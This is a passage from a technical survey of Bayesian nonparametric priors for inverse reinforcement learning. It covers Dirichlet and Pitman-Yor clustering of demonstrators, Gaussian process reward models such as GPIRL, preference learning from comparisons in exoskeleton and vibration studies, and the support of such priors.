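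The first test used an eight-by-eight grid divided into 16 regions, each with its own reward weight. Three simulated agents had different randomly chosen weights, most of them zero. Grouping brought little benefit with few demonstrations per agent. As the number of demonstrations grew, DPM-BIRL had lower value loss than separate inference, and it beat the 2011 method whether that method allowed three, six or nine types.

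The second test used a simulated three-lane road with other slow-moving cars. Two drivers liked to go fast and avoided collisions, one preferring the left lane and the other the right. The third drove slowly and preferred to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three demonstrations of 40 steps, and the averages below are over ten such data sets.

| Method | Value loss | Types found | Value loss on new demonstrations |
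|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inference | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| 2011 method, at most 3 types | 4.53 | 2.20 | 4.14 |
| 2011 method, at most 6 types | 0.89 | 3.10 | 0.82 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform G0 | 0.35 | 3.30 | 0.32 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal G0 | 0.36 | 3.10 | 0.30 |

Pooling demonstrations within types cut value loss by about a third compared with separate inference. The 2011 method did worst when limited to three types, the true number, because it tended to get stuck in a poor grouping.

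The number of types depended slightly on the base measure, with 3.30 under the uniform distribution and 3.10 under the normal. A count near three is weak evidence by itself, since nine demonstrations and α = 1 would give an expected 2.83 types before any data. The groups matched the drivers almost perfectly, with F-scores of 0.98 and 0.99, which is better evidence, although the drivers were very easy to tell apart.

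Value loss doesn't measure whether the rewards themselves are right, since potential shaping leaves it at zero in the original environment.

In a third test, four people with different playing styles each supplied three demonstrations of the video game Mario Bros., and DPM-BIRL reported five types. Choi and Kim count one mistake, in which the program grouped a demonstration by the player who collected coins and avoided enemies with those of the expert, who was good at both collecting coins and killing enemies. The program also split the three demonstrations of a player who killed enemies and avoided coins into two types, with coin weights of −1.00 and −0.42. This split might be useful to a designer who wants to know how strongly each player dislikes coins, but it is an error if the goal is to count kinds of players.

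### A Pitman-Yor prior for tumours

At least one published reward-learning system uses a Pitman-Yor prior. Kalantari, Nelson and Chia (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Advancing Cancer Research*, adapted DPM-BIRL to study how tumours develop. They kept its reward update and replaced its sequential rule with the Pitman-Yor weights. They reasoned that a Dirichlet process favours a few large clusters, while the sources of real demonstrations may contribute very unequal amounts of data.

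The first test used an eight-by-eight grid, with discounts of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. When three simulated experts supplied very unequal numbers of demonstrations, a positive discount could improve on the Dirichlet process. A discount of 1 did badly and didn't improve with more data. The definition of the Pitman-Yor process excludes this value because a type with one member would have weight zero, so the prior would never put two members in the same type.

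These tests support the Pitman-Yor prior less than they might seem to, because they involve three types of unequal size, while the prior expects a long tail of small types. The discount mainly makes it easier to open new types, which could help a rarely seen expert get a separate type. It does not even out the sizes of types, because it takes proportionally more weight from small types than from large ones.

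For the cancer data, the "person" is a lineage of tumour cells, the actions are mutations in 1,084 genes, and the reward stands for growth and survival. Kalantari and colleagues reconstructed 215,000 possible sequences of mutations from the tumours of 27 patients with colorectal cancer. The reward function with the highest posterior probability led to mutations in APC, KRAS and SMAD4, in an order that matches the established account of the disease. This is encouraging for the reward model, but it tests only one inferred reward function and not whether the discount led to the right number of them.

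### Dividing up a single demonstration

The same rule can divide one person's behaviour into parts. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Michini and How treat each recorded action as a customer in the restaurant and each table as a subgoal. A subgoal is a reward function with a positive reward at one state and zero everywhere else. Someone who walks to the shop, then to the post office and then home has three subgoals, and the program has to infer the places and which place each step was aimed at.

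To save computation, Michini and How allow only states the person actually visited to be subgoals, so the program can solve one planning problem per visited state at the start and reuse the solutions. In their grid of 400 states, this initial planning took 15.3 seconds and each round afterward took 0.21 seconds, compared with 1.16 to 3.27 seconds per round for three established methods. The restriction assumes that the person reached every subgoal they had. If someone sets out for the post office but turns back because of rain, the method cannot identify the post office as a subgoal.

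Michini and How tested their subgoal method on a round trip in which the demonstrator visited three places and returned to the start. It found all four subgoals. The three established methods never matched the behaviour, because each fits one fixed reward function, which can't explain both leaving the starting point and later heading back to it. When a single reward function generated the data, the subgoal method predicted actions about as well as the others.

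The method ignores the order of actions when it groups them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) builds on the method to model intentions that change over time. A "type" in this work is a group of decisions by one person, so the number of subgoals doesn't indicate how many kinds of people there are.

### Grouping with maximum entropy

Other researchers kept the number of types open but changed the model of behaviour. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assigns each complete run of states and actions a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The Boltzmann likelihood assigns probabilities one choice at a time, which can bias the result when some routes involve more choices than others.

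Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combined the maximum-entropy model with the Chinese restaurant process. They tested it on 25 demonstrations of aggressive driving and 25 of evasive driving. In a simple grid, the program found two types, and values of α from 3 to 10 gave similar results. In a more realistic simulator, it found five types, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations. They interpret the three small types as inconsistent demonstrations that the program usefully set aside. This is plausible because a fairly crude controller generated the driving. But an analyst who didn't know there were two driving styles could have read the same output as evidence for five.

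Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, turned the whole problem into a single optimisation. They look for types whose behaviour is as random as possible while still matching the demonstrations, and add a term that rewards a concentrated set of type shares:

Σ pₖ log pₖ

This sum is 0 when everyone belongs to one type and −0.69 when there are two equal types, so it favours fewer types. The concentration parameter α does not appear in the final objective. The strength of this preference instead comes from the fixed weight on the sum, which an analyst might not think of as a prior.

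They applied the method to sorting onions. Workers at a real farm either picked up and inspected onions one at a time, or rolled many at once to look for blemishes. A simulated robot arm demonstrated both techniques. The method found two types in most runs and only one type in a few.

Arora and colleagues then had the robot sort onions using the inferred rewards. With 12 blemished onions on the table, the expert removed 4 by careful inspection, compared with 3 for their method and 2 for DPM-BIRL. By rolling, the expert removed 8, compared with 6 for their method and 5 for DPM-BIRL. Their method identified careful inspection as a separate technique, but it inferred too small a weight on the feature meant to stop the robot from picking up the same onion and putting it back, so the robot sometimes did this repeatedly when inspecting carefully.

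### Correct types with wrong rewards

A more extreme example is Katupilla and Lakshminath's July 2026 reimplementation of Choi and Kim's approach. Their rewards are weighted sums of 16 features recording the colours of nearby objects, and G0 is a standard normal distribution for each weight. A run with α = 5 and 500 rounds of updates produced the perfect grouping of red-seekers and blue-seekers mentioned earlier. Under the prior alone, the expected number of types among 20 demonstrations is about 8.5, so the data clearly outweighed the prior.

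The result was less stable than this suggests. Katupilla and Lakshminath also ran the program for 300 rounds with different values of α, scoring the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect grouping and about 0 for random grouping. At α = 1, 3 and 5, the program reported three types and scored 0.458. At α = 7 and α = 10, it reported four types and scored 0.667 and 0.547. The true number was two. As α goes from 1 to 10, the expected number of types under the prior rises from 3.6 to 11.3, so the reported number was much less sensitive to α than the prior was. But these runs had not converged, and each value of α had only one run, so they are weak evidence of how α affects the posterior.

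They then added a third kind of expert, who sought black objects and avoided green ones. The scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and raising α as far as 15 did not help. In their abstract, they report that the program found three types in all runs, but in the detailed results for one grid, it found three types only temporarily and then repeatedly merged two of them. This was probably because the experts behaved too similarly. The default grid contained no blue objects, so an expert who wanted blue and disliked red could only avoid red, much as an expert indifferent to both might do on the way to a black object. A second grid contained all three colours the experts sought, but their routes still overlapped.

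The way the software is implemented can also produce extra types. To save time, Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the demonstrations among several processors, each of which updated its own copy of the rewards. The program then treated two copies as the same type only if their weights differed by less than a millionth. With eight processors it ran 4.79 times as fast, but the grouping score fell from 0.800 to 0.140. With 16 processors it reported 16 to 18 types among the 20 demonstrations, and the score was 0.035.

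The inferred rewards were inaccurate even when the grouping was perfect. Katupilla and Lakshminath rescaled every set of weights to length 1 and measured the distance from each true set to the nearest inferred one. In the run with perfect grouping, the average distance was 1.355. The angle between two unit vectors a distance d apart has cosine 1 − d²/2, so this distance corresponds to a cosine of 0.08 and an angle of about 85 degrees. Identical weights would be 0 degrees apart, and orthogonal weights would be 90 degrees apart.

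With 16 features, two randomly chosen sets of weights would score about 1.3 on the same measure. Katupilla and Lakshminath describe the weights on red and blue as accurately recovered, which is hard to reconcile with a distance of 1.355. A single reward fitted to everyone had a smaller error of 1.194, or 73 degrees, but the comparison is imperfect because they matched that reward only to the closer of the two true types. The runs that stopped at 300 rounds with α = 5 or less grouped the demonstrations much worse, but their error was only about 1.05, or 64 degrees. Those runs had three inferred rewards to choose from, which makes a close match easier.

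Grouping requires much less than recovering a reward. The program only has to find one reward that makes the red-seekers' actions more probable and another that makes the blue-seekers' actions more probable, and very different weights can do that. On the default grid, the weight on blue has no effect on behaviour, so its posterior stays the same as its prior under G0, a normal distribution around zero, however many demonstrations there are. If the true weights on red and blue are equal in size, an estimate with exactly the right weight on red and zeros elsewhere would still be at 45 degrees to the true weight vector.

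## Gaussian processes over a single reward function

The reward for each of Choi and Kim's types is a weighted sum of features, so a given feature always moves the reward in the same direction. A driver who enjoys speed except near police cars doesn't fit this form unless the analyst thinks to add a feature for the combination. With a Gaussian process prior, the analyst states how closely the rewards of two situations are likely to match, given how alike the situations are, instead of choosing a fixed form for the reward.

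### Mean and kernel

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The mean function m(x) gives the expected reward at input x, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the rewards at x and x′. Together they specify the process completely. The most common kernel is the squared exponential, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel:

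k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

Here s² is the variance of the reward at any single input, and the length scale ℓ is the distance over which the correlation fades.

Suppose the only input is how full the kitchen sink is, from 0 to 1, with a prior mean of zero everywhere, s = 1 and ℓ = 0.3. The rewards at two fill levels have a correlation of 0.95 if the levels differ by 0.1, 0.61 if they differ by 0.3, and 0.01 if they differ by 0.9. If the analyst learns that the reward at 0.2 is exactly 2, the mean at 0.5 rises from 0 to 1.21 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.80. The mean at 0.8 rises only to 0.27, because estimates return to the prior mean away from the data. The analyst has not observed the reward of a half-full sink, so the size of the update there comes entirely from the kernel.

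The kernel also implies how strong a preference between two situations is likely to be. Before any data, the difference between two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.33 if the sinks differ by 0.1, and 1.41 if they differ by 0.9.

### How GPIRL works

In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced a method called GPIRL that infers such a reward function from demonstrations. Ordinary Gaussian process regression learns from noisy measurements of the function itself. Here nobody measures the reward, so GPIRL has to connect it to actions through a likelihood:

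Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ × (the expected value of V(s′) over next states s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), with the sum running over all actions a

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

This "soft" Bellman equation differs from the equation for Q\* in how it values the next state. If two actions there have Q-values of 1 and 0, Q\* uses the larger, 1, while the soft value is log(e + 1), or about 1.31. The extra 0.31 arises because the model gives the person a bonus for keeping choices random, as in the model that Cao and colleagues analysed. The formula is also smooth, so an optimiser can follow its gradient.

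The kernel has a separate relevance weight λₖ for each feature k:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

Each weight equals 1/ℓₖ², where ℓₖ is that feature's length scale, and GPIRL learns the weights from the demonstrations. If two states differ by 2 in one feature and agree in all the others, their rewards have a correlation of 0.14 when that feature's weight is 1, and 0.98 when it is 0.01. A feature with a weight of zero has no effect on the reward.

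Computing with this kernel requires inverting a matrix with one row per state, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. GPIRL therefore estimates rewards directly only at a smaller set of states, the inducing points. Levine and colleagues used every state visited in the demonstrations and added random states to reach a chosen number. In principle, the number needed depends on how complicated the reward is, and two well-placed points are enough for a reward with only two constant regions.

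Let u be the list of rewards at the inducing points. Given u, the Gaussian process leaves a normal distribution over the rewards of all the other states. An exact calculation would average the likelihood over that distribution, but this average has no closed form, so GPIRL replaces the distribution with its mean:

r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u

K_uu holds the kernel values between inducing points, and K_ru holds those between all states and the inducing points. In the sink example, keeping only the mean would give a reward of 1.21 and discard the standard deviation of 0.80. The justification is that the mean is also the most likely reward in a new environment. However, the output is then a single reward function, with no record of which parts are well supported. Levine and colleagues point out that a planner could use the variance to act cautiously or to ask for more demonstrations, as Bajgar and colleagues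 later did with their posterior.

Finally, GPIRL searches for the rewards u and the kernel settings together, maximising (up to a constant)

log P(demonstrations | r) − ½ uᵀK_uu⁻¹u − ½ log |K_uu| + log P(s², λ)

The first term measures how well the reward explains the behaviour. The second penalises rewards that vary in ways the kernel makes unlikely, and the third favours simpler kernels, under which the rewards of different states are correlated. The last term is a prior on the kernel settings. Because the objective can have several peaks, the program restarts the search a few times from random starting points.

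Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't affect the first term, so the second term determines the overall level.

### Why the kernel needed its own prior

Without the prior on kernel settings, the score has no maximum. Dividing s and all the rewards in u by ten leaves the second term unchanged and raises the third by 2.3 for every inducing point. The first term falls, but only to its value for random behaviour, which is −206 for 128 recorded choices among five actions. With 100 inducing points, each further division by ten adds 230 to the score. The score therefore grows without limit as the inferred rewards approach zero and the predicted choices become random. The same can happen if all the relevance weights shrink towards zero.

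Ordinary regression doesn't have this problem because the measurements are fixed, so a kernel with almost no variance would make them very improbable. In GPIRL, the rewards can shrink along with the kernel's variance. Averaging over u instead of maximising over it would also prevent the collapse, because the average probability of the demonstrations can't exceed one.

Levine and colleagues first adjusted the kernel by treating the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy. No two points are then perfectly correlated as long as at least one feature matters. They then added this prior:

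log P(s², λ) = −½ tr(K_uu⁻²) − Σ log(λₖ + 1)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace term falls to minus infinity as the reward at one inducing point becomes an exact function of the reward at another, or as s² goes to zero, so it rules out both kinds of collapse. The sum over features favours explanations that depend on few features.

The trace term also affects the size of the inferred rewards. If the inducing points were uncorrelated and their rewards close to zero, the sum of the trace term and the third term of the objective would be largest at s² = 1.41. An analyst who adds the trace term only to stop the collapse therefore also imposes a preference about how large rewards are. The term also depends on where the inducing points are, so the prior changes with the places the demonstrator visited.

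### Rewards with sharp edges

The squared exponential kernel assumes that the reward is equally smooth everywhere. Many plausible rewards are flat over wide regions and then change suddenly, as when a driver doesn't care about a police car until it is within two car lengths. A long length scale blurs the change, while a short one lets the model infer little about the rest of a flat region from evidence in one part of it.

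To handle such rewards, Levine and colleagues passed each continuous feature through an S-shaped function before computing distances:

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/c))

With m = 3 and c = 0.2, the inputs 2 and 4 become 0.007 and 0.993, while 5 and 7 both become almost exactly 1. The kernel therefore treats a gap of 2 as large across the edge at 3 but as almost zero further out. GPIRL learns m and c along with everything else, which makes the search harder. If c becomes small before m reaches the right place, the gradient with respect to m vanishes and the edge stays where it is, so the random restarts matter most for this kernel.

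### Objectworld and the highway

The main test used objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid with randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. The reward is positive in cells within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of outer colour 2, negative in cells that meet only the first condition, and zero elsewhere. No weighted sum of distances can express this, because being near colour 1 is good or bad depending on colour 2. The inner colours don't affect the reward, and in some tests Levine and colleagues added as many as ten more outer colours that don't affect it either.

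The researchers measured value loss, as Choi and Kim did, in the original grid and in four new ones with different object placements, and repeated each test eight times. With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL consistently found rewards that performed as well as the true reward and also worked well in the new grids. Sixteen demonstrations of eight steps each can cover at most 128 of the 1,024 cells. GPIRL could do well elsewhere because its kernel let it apply what it had learned to cells with similar features. A maximum-entropy method with a linear reward did worse, as did an earlier method that builds new features from logical combinations but assumes the expert is always optimal.

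This success depended on the features. GPIRL received the distance to the nearest object of each colour, including the two distances that determine the true reward. It still had to learn which inputs mattered and how they combined. The demonstrations also came from the same soft model of behaviour that GPIRL assumes. Levine and colleagues say that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and that they would expect those methods to do about as well as GPIRL with good linear features.

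They also tested GPIRL on a simulated highway, with demonstrations from both people and a program. The task was to drive as fast as possible, but at no more than twice the speed of other traffic when the police were within two car lengths. On the program's demonstrations, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the original road when all features were discrete, but much better on new roads. The other methods had found incorrect rewards that still produced reasonable driving on the original road. GPIRL did about as well with human demonstrations as with simulated ones, which is some evidence that its model of behaviour tolerates real mistakes. But the people were trying to follow a stated rule, so the experiment doesn't test whether the prior suits people's own preferences.

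### Separate actions and learned features

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, let the reward depend on the action as well as the state by giving each action its own Gaussian process. They assume these processes are independent, so under the prior, the reward for washing up in one state is informative about the reward for washing up in similar states, but not about the reward for leaving. They record each observed choice as a set of preferences for the chosen action over the others, and model each preference with a likelihood that Chu and Ghahramani developed for direct comparisons.

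The problem is simpler when the analyst knows the whole policy and assumes that it is optimal. The most probable reward is then the one closest to the prior mean among all the rewards that make the policy optimal, and convex optimisation can find it efficiently. The prior mean has to be chosen carefully, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. If the prior mean is zero everywhere, the most probable reward is too.

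GPIRL assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) relaxes this assumption by stacking two Gaussian processes. The first turns the given features into new, unobserved ones, and the second turns those into rewards. Suppose someone likes a room at 18 or 24 degrees but not at 21. A single Gaussian process with a short length scale can represent this taste, but then evidence about 18 degrees barely changes its prediction for 24. A deep Gaussian process can learn an intermediate feature that is the same at both temperatures, such as the distance from 21.

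Jin and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on objectworld, highway driving and a new benchmark with a more complicated reward. Both of its layers are still smooth functions of the original features with a mean of zero, so the method can't use a distinction that those features leave out.

### Learning from comparisons

A person can also reveal a reward function by repeatedly saying which of two options they prefer. In 2005, Chu and Ghahramani placed a Gaussian process prior on the reward f and assumed that the person perceives each option's reward with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation √2σ, so

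P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is the probit likelihood. It works much like the Boltzmann likelihood for a single choice between two actions, with a slightly different curve.

*Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) points out that the posterior after such answers isn't normal, even if the kernel settings are known. The usual remedy is the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable f and fits a normal distribution around it using the curvature of the log posterior at that point. Sampling is a slower alternative.

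The same answer can have different effects depending on the kernel. Suppose ℓ = 0.3, s = 1, and comparison noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. After one answer that A is better than B, the expected difference in reward is 1.11 if the options are 0.9 apart, but only 0.22 if they are 0.1 apart.

The kernel also influences which questions are worth asking, and therefore which data the analyst collects. A common rule is to choose the pair with the largest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if f were known. Bıyık and colleagues applied this rule to the model in 2020. A question scores highly if the model can't predict the answer but the person could give it easily. Two identical options score zero, because even someone who knew f could only guess. With the settings above, the first question yields about 0.85 bits if the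 options are 0.9 apart and 0.46 bits if they are 0.1 apart, so a learner that starts with this kernel will tend to ask about very different options first.

### Vibrations and exoskeletons

These methods are still used where each answer takes a person time or effort. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026) personalised the vibration of a game controller for 13 people. Four numbers described each vibration: its intensity, the balance between two motors, the rhythm, and the fraction of each pulse during which the motors run. Participants made 40 comparisons chosen by information gain, which took about 13 minutes, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The model assigned a noise level of 9.0 to the least confident answers and 0.01 to the most confident.

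Zhang and colleagues use a zero mean and a squared exponential kernel, assuming that nearby settings have similar value to the user. A single length scale covers all four parameters after rescaling, so under the prior a tenth of the range in rhythm is equivalent to a tenth of the range in intensity. The model predicted 92.3 per cent of the validation choices. These choices were fairly easy, since three of the four comparisons per person paired the predicted best vibration with one the model ranked clearly lower. Participants also tuned a favourite vibration by hand, and on average the model ranked it above 81 per cent of the available settings.

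For a hip exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps the wearer walk, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six parameters with only 20 comparisons. Their kernel deals with the unknown constant in an unusual way:

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²) − exp(−θ‖x − x₀‖² − θ‖x′ − x₀‖²)

At the starting setting x₀, the variance is 1 − 1 = 0 and the mean is zero, so the reward there is exactly zero and every other reward is relative to it. Liu and colleagues set θ = 0.1, which gives a length scale of about 2.2. Five participants preferred the tuned assistance to randomly generated assistance 90.7 per cent of the time.

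*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) investigates when a smoothness assumption helps and when it does harm. A wearer's preferred assistance may change with walking speed or the weight they lift, and learning it separately for each condition takes many trials. Baek and colleagues therefore use one Gaussian process over both the assistance settings and the conditions, with zero mean and a squared exponential kernel. In their simulations, with every input rescaled to between 0 and 1, the length scale is 0.30 for settings and 0.50 for conditions.

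They chose this kernel because they expected preferences to vary smoothly across conditions, since muscle activity also varies with speed and load. A short length scale would make conditions nearly unrelated in the model, and a long one would favour the same preferences in every condition. With five evenly spaced conditions and a length scale of 0.50, the reward of a given setting has a correlation of 0.88 between neighbouring conditions and 0.14 between the two extremes. They kept these values fixed across simulated users instead of estimating them.

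The simulations varied how smoothly the true preferences changed across conditions and measured the correlation between inferred and true rewards. Compared with learning each condition separately, sharing information across conditions raised the correlation by 0.12 when preferences changed smoothly and lowered it by 0.12 when preferences in different conditions were unrelated. Sharing made no difference when the true preferences were an equal mixture of the two.

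They then analysed data from nine people who had tried an ankle or an elbow exoskeleton. As expected, preferences were generally more similar in similar conditions. With five trials per condition, sharing raised the correlation with the reference preferences from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. By 20 trials, sharing barely helped for the ankle and slightly lowered the correlation for the elbow.

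The reference preferences were themselves estimated with Gaussian processes, fitted to each person's full data in each condition, so these correlations can't show whether smoothness across the assistance settings was a good assumption. Predicting unseen answers is a more independent test. Sharing predicted them better than separate learning did for both devices, but the elbow predictions were still poor. After five trials per condition, their average negative log probability was 1.006, compared with 1.099 for giving equal probability to "A", "B" and "tie".

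A model can learn from comparisons without assuming that the reward function is smooth. *DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a shallow decision tree, which gives every option in a region the same reward and lets the reward jump at the boundaries. On eight benchmark functions, it found good options about as efficiently as Gaussian processes did, particularly when the function was rugged.

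### Why neural networks replaced them in high dimensions

With many input dimensions, most options are far apart. If each of d parameters runs from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two random options is d/6. For a length scale of ℓ = 0.3, the correlation between rewards at that distance is 0.02 with four parameters and 0.0001 with ten, so an answer about one option gives almost no information about a typical other option. A longer length scale increases the correlation but assumes a smoother reward.

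A second obstacle is computation, because the standard calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons makes it take eight times as long. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) compared a Gaussian process with a neural network on a standard test function, with a limit of ten hours per run. In two dimensions, the Gaussian process completed about 850 comparisons on average, and the network's final error was 44 per cent lower. In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the network completed all 4,000. In 50 dimensions, the Gaussian process was infeasible.

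The memory failure was probably specific to that implementation. A kernel matrix for the 1,300 options in 650 comparisons takes only about 14 megabytes. Inducing points would reduce the memory needed further, but they would not solve the problem of distance. A neural network avoids that problem by learning its own features, so it can treat two options as similar even if their raw descriptions are far apart. This is one reason reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's comparisons, uses neural networks as reward models.

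A standard neural reward model gives a point estimate without a posterior. Cercola and colleagues estimate some of the uncertainty by applying the Laplace approximation to the network's last layer, which has about 512 parameters in their language-model experiment. This captures uncertainty about how the learned features combine into a reward, but treats the features as known.

Bajgar and colleagues combine the two approaches. A neural network gives each state and action an expected Q-value, a standard deviation and a position in a learned space, and a squared exponential kernel on those positions gives the correlations between Q-values. They model these correlations explicitly because adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves behaviour unchanged, so uncertainty about one Q-value is linked to uncertainty about the others. The network learns these quantities only where it has training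 data, so they recommend including states the expert never visited in that data.

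## Support: which values the prior can represent

Base measures and kernels make some reward functions more probable than others, and enough data can often correct that. But if the prior gives a set of reward functions probability zero, the posterior does too, however much data there is, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood.

The support of a prior is the smallest closed set to which the prior gives probability one. Usually, a point is in the support exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it, however small. If θ has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, 0.7 is in the support and 3 is not. The meaning of a neighbourhood is obvious for a single number, but for whole populations there are several reasonable definitions, and they lead to different supports.

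### What counts as close

Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, wanted a prior with large support and a posterior people could calculate, and warned that the two aims may conflict. He worked out the support of the Dirichlet process under two definitions of closeness.

Under set-by-set convergence, two populations are close if they have nearly the same share of people in each of a finite list of arbitrary regions. The support then consists of the populations that are absolutely continuous with respect to G0, which are those with nobody in any region to which G0 gives probability zero. This follows from the imaginary head counts αG0(A). If G0(A) is zero, the share of people in A is zero with certainty, so no draw from the process comes near a population with a tenth of its members there. If the regions divide up all the possible values and each has positive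 probability under G0, the Dirichlet distribution gives positive density to every combination of positive shares.

Under convergence in distribution, the list may contain only regions whose boundaries hold none of the target population. This restriction makes it easier for two populations to be close, so the support grows to include every population whose support lies inside the support of G0.

Suppose half the people in a population have θ = 0 and half have θ = 4, and G0 is the standard normal distribution. G0 gives the exact value 4 probability zero, so this population is outside the prior's support under set-by-set convergence. It is inside the support under convergence in distribution, because G0 gives positive probability to every interval around 0 and around 4. The prior can still give very little probability to populations close to this one. With α = 1, the chance that at least 40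 per cent of people have θ within 0.1 of 4 is about one in 40,000.

The set-by-set result oddly implies that if G0 is continuous, every population drawn from the process lies outside the support, because each population is a list of separate values and G0 gives that list probability zero. *Bayesian analysis for a generalised Dirichlet process prior* (Hjort, 2000) defines support by neighbourhoods. That definition still makes sense here, but "the smallest closed set with probability one" does not.

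Convergence in distribution is the natural choice for predicting behaviour. If everyone has θ = 0 in one population and θ = 0.01 in another, an observer needs about 40,000 readings before the difference in their averages reaches two standard errors. But some questions about values depend on exact points, such as what share of people are completely indifferent to others' benefit. That share is 100 per cent in the first population and zero in the second, although the two are close in distribution. An analyst who cares about that question can give θ = 0 positive probability in G0, and populations with any share of completely indifferent people then qualify under both definitions. *On Dependent Dirichlet Processes for General Polish Spaces* (2022) similarly notes that when a model lets the population change with a variable such as age, requiring closeness in distribution separately at each age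 is often too weak for statistical applications.

Ferguson stated his second result only for real numbers. Majumdar (1992), in *On topological support of Dirichlet prior*, proved it for any separable metric space, which covers reward functions such as lists of rewards for 100 states and continuous functions on a bounded region.

*On the topological support of species sampling priors* (Bissiri and Ongaro, 2014) shows that the Pitman-Yor process has the largest support, under convergence in distribution, of any prior with the same average population. If that average, G0, gives probability zero to everything outside some closed set, then the average share of people outside the set is zero. Shares can't be negative, so the share itself is zero with probability one. Changing α or adding a discount therefore cannot bring back a value that G0 excludes.

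### What large support guarantees

Statisticians designed these priors to have large support, so these results can be used to answer worries about hidden restrictions. *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?* (2015), which studies a family that includes the Pitman-Yor process, treats large support as essential to being nonparametric. *Dependent Bayesian nonparametric modeling of compositional data using random Bernstein polynomials* (2021) calls full support almost a "necessary" property.

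The reply is correct about the shape of a population. If an analyst assumes that θ is normally distributed and puts a prior only on its mean and variance, no amount of data can produce a posterior population with two separate peaks. Hjort calls such a set of distributions "thin" because the prior assigns probability zero to the natural neighbourhoods around most distributions. A Dirichlet process with a normal base measure allows two peaks, a long tail on one side, or any other shape.

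With a normal base measure, draws from a Dirichlet process can come arbitrarily close to any probability measure, but they are always discrete. *Prior based model checking* (2016) slightly overstates this when it concludes that the process "can choose any probability measure". *dirichletprocess* (2026), which describes software for fitting these models, similarly contrasts parametric priors with nonparametric priors over "the whole space of probability densities", but a draw from a Dirichlet process has no density until a mixture model adds noise to it.

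The guarantee also applies only to reward functions in the space over which the analyst places the process. Full support is necessary for learning but not sufficient, since a prior can have it and still lead to the wrong answer as data accumulate.

### Exactly the same values

A process that generates only discrete populations can still have continuous ones in its support, because a population of many types, each with a small share, can approximate a smooth one. For example, twenty types of equal size, suitably placed, match the cumulative distribution of any continuous population of θ to within 2.5 percentage points. Similarly, the fractions leave gaps everywhere on the number line, yet the smallest closed set that contains them all is the whole line.

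The approximation requires small types. Bissiri and Ongaro prove that a prior in this family has full support exactly when, for every size, the largest type has a positive probability of being smaller. A program that caps the number of types at K fails this condition because the largest type must hold at least 1/K of the people. The cap excludes every continuous population and every population in which all types are smaller than 1/K. This restriction is serious when K = 3, but when K = 20, a population the capped prior can't represent may be almost indistinguishable from one it can.

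Because draws are discrete, two people can have exactly the same reward function. When G0 is continuous, the probability of this under the sequential rule is 1/(1 + α), which is one half for α = 1 and 17 per cent for α = 5. Twenty people form 190 pairs, so with α = 1 the expected number of matching pairs is 95. Under a Pitman-Yor process the probability is (1 − σ)/(1 + α), or a quarter when α = 1 and σ = 0.5.

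Ferguson obtained the same number without the sequential rule. The probability of a match is the expected sum of squared shares, which depends only on α, so he could choose the simplest base measure, with half its probability at −1 and half at +1. The population mean is then the share at +1 minus the share at −1. Its expected square equals the expected sum of squared shares, and the Beta distribution gives its value as 1/(1 + α).

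He also gave an example in which discreteness ruins an analysis. Suppose an analyst observes numbers between 0 and 1 and tests whether they come from a uniform distribution, using a Dirichlet process with a uniform base measure and α = 1 as the alternative. Under this alternative, each new value is either an exact copy of an earlier one or a fresh draw from the uniform distribution. If no two values are equal, they must all be fresh draws, so their positions have the same distribution under the alternative as under the uniform hypothesis.

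The only difference is that twenty values without a match have probability 1/20! under the alternative. The evidence therefore favours the uniform distribution by about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ to one, even if all twenty values lie between 0 and 0.1. The only Bayesian test that uses the data and does not randomise rejects uniformity if two values are exactly equal. Ferguson observes that this really tests whether the distribution is continuous or discrete.

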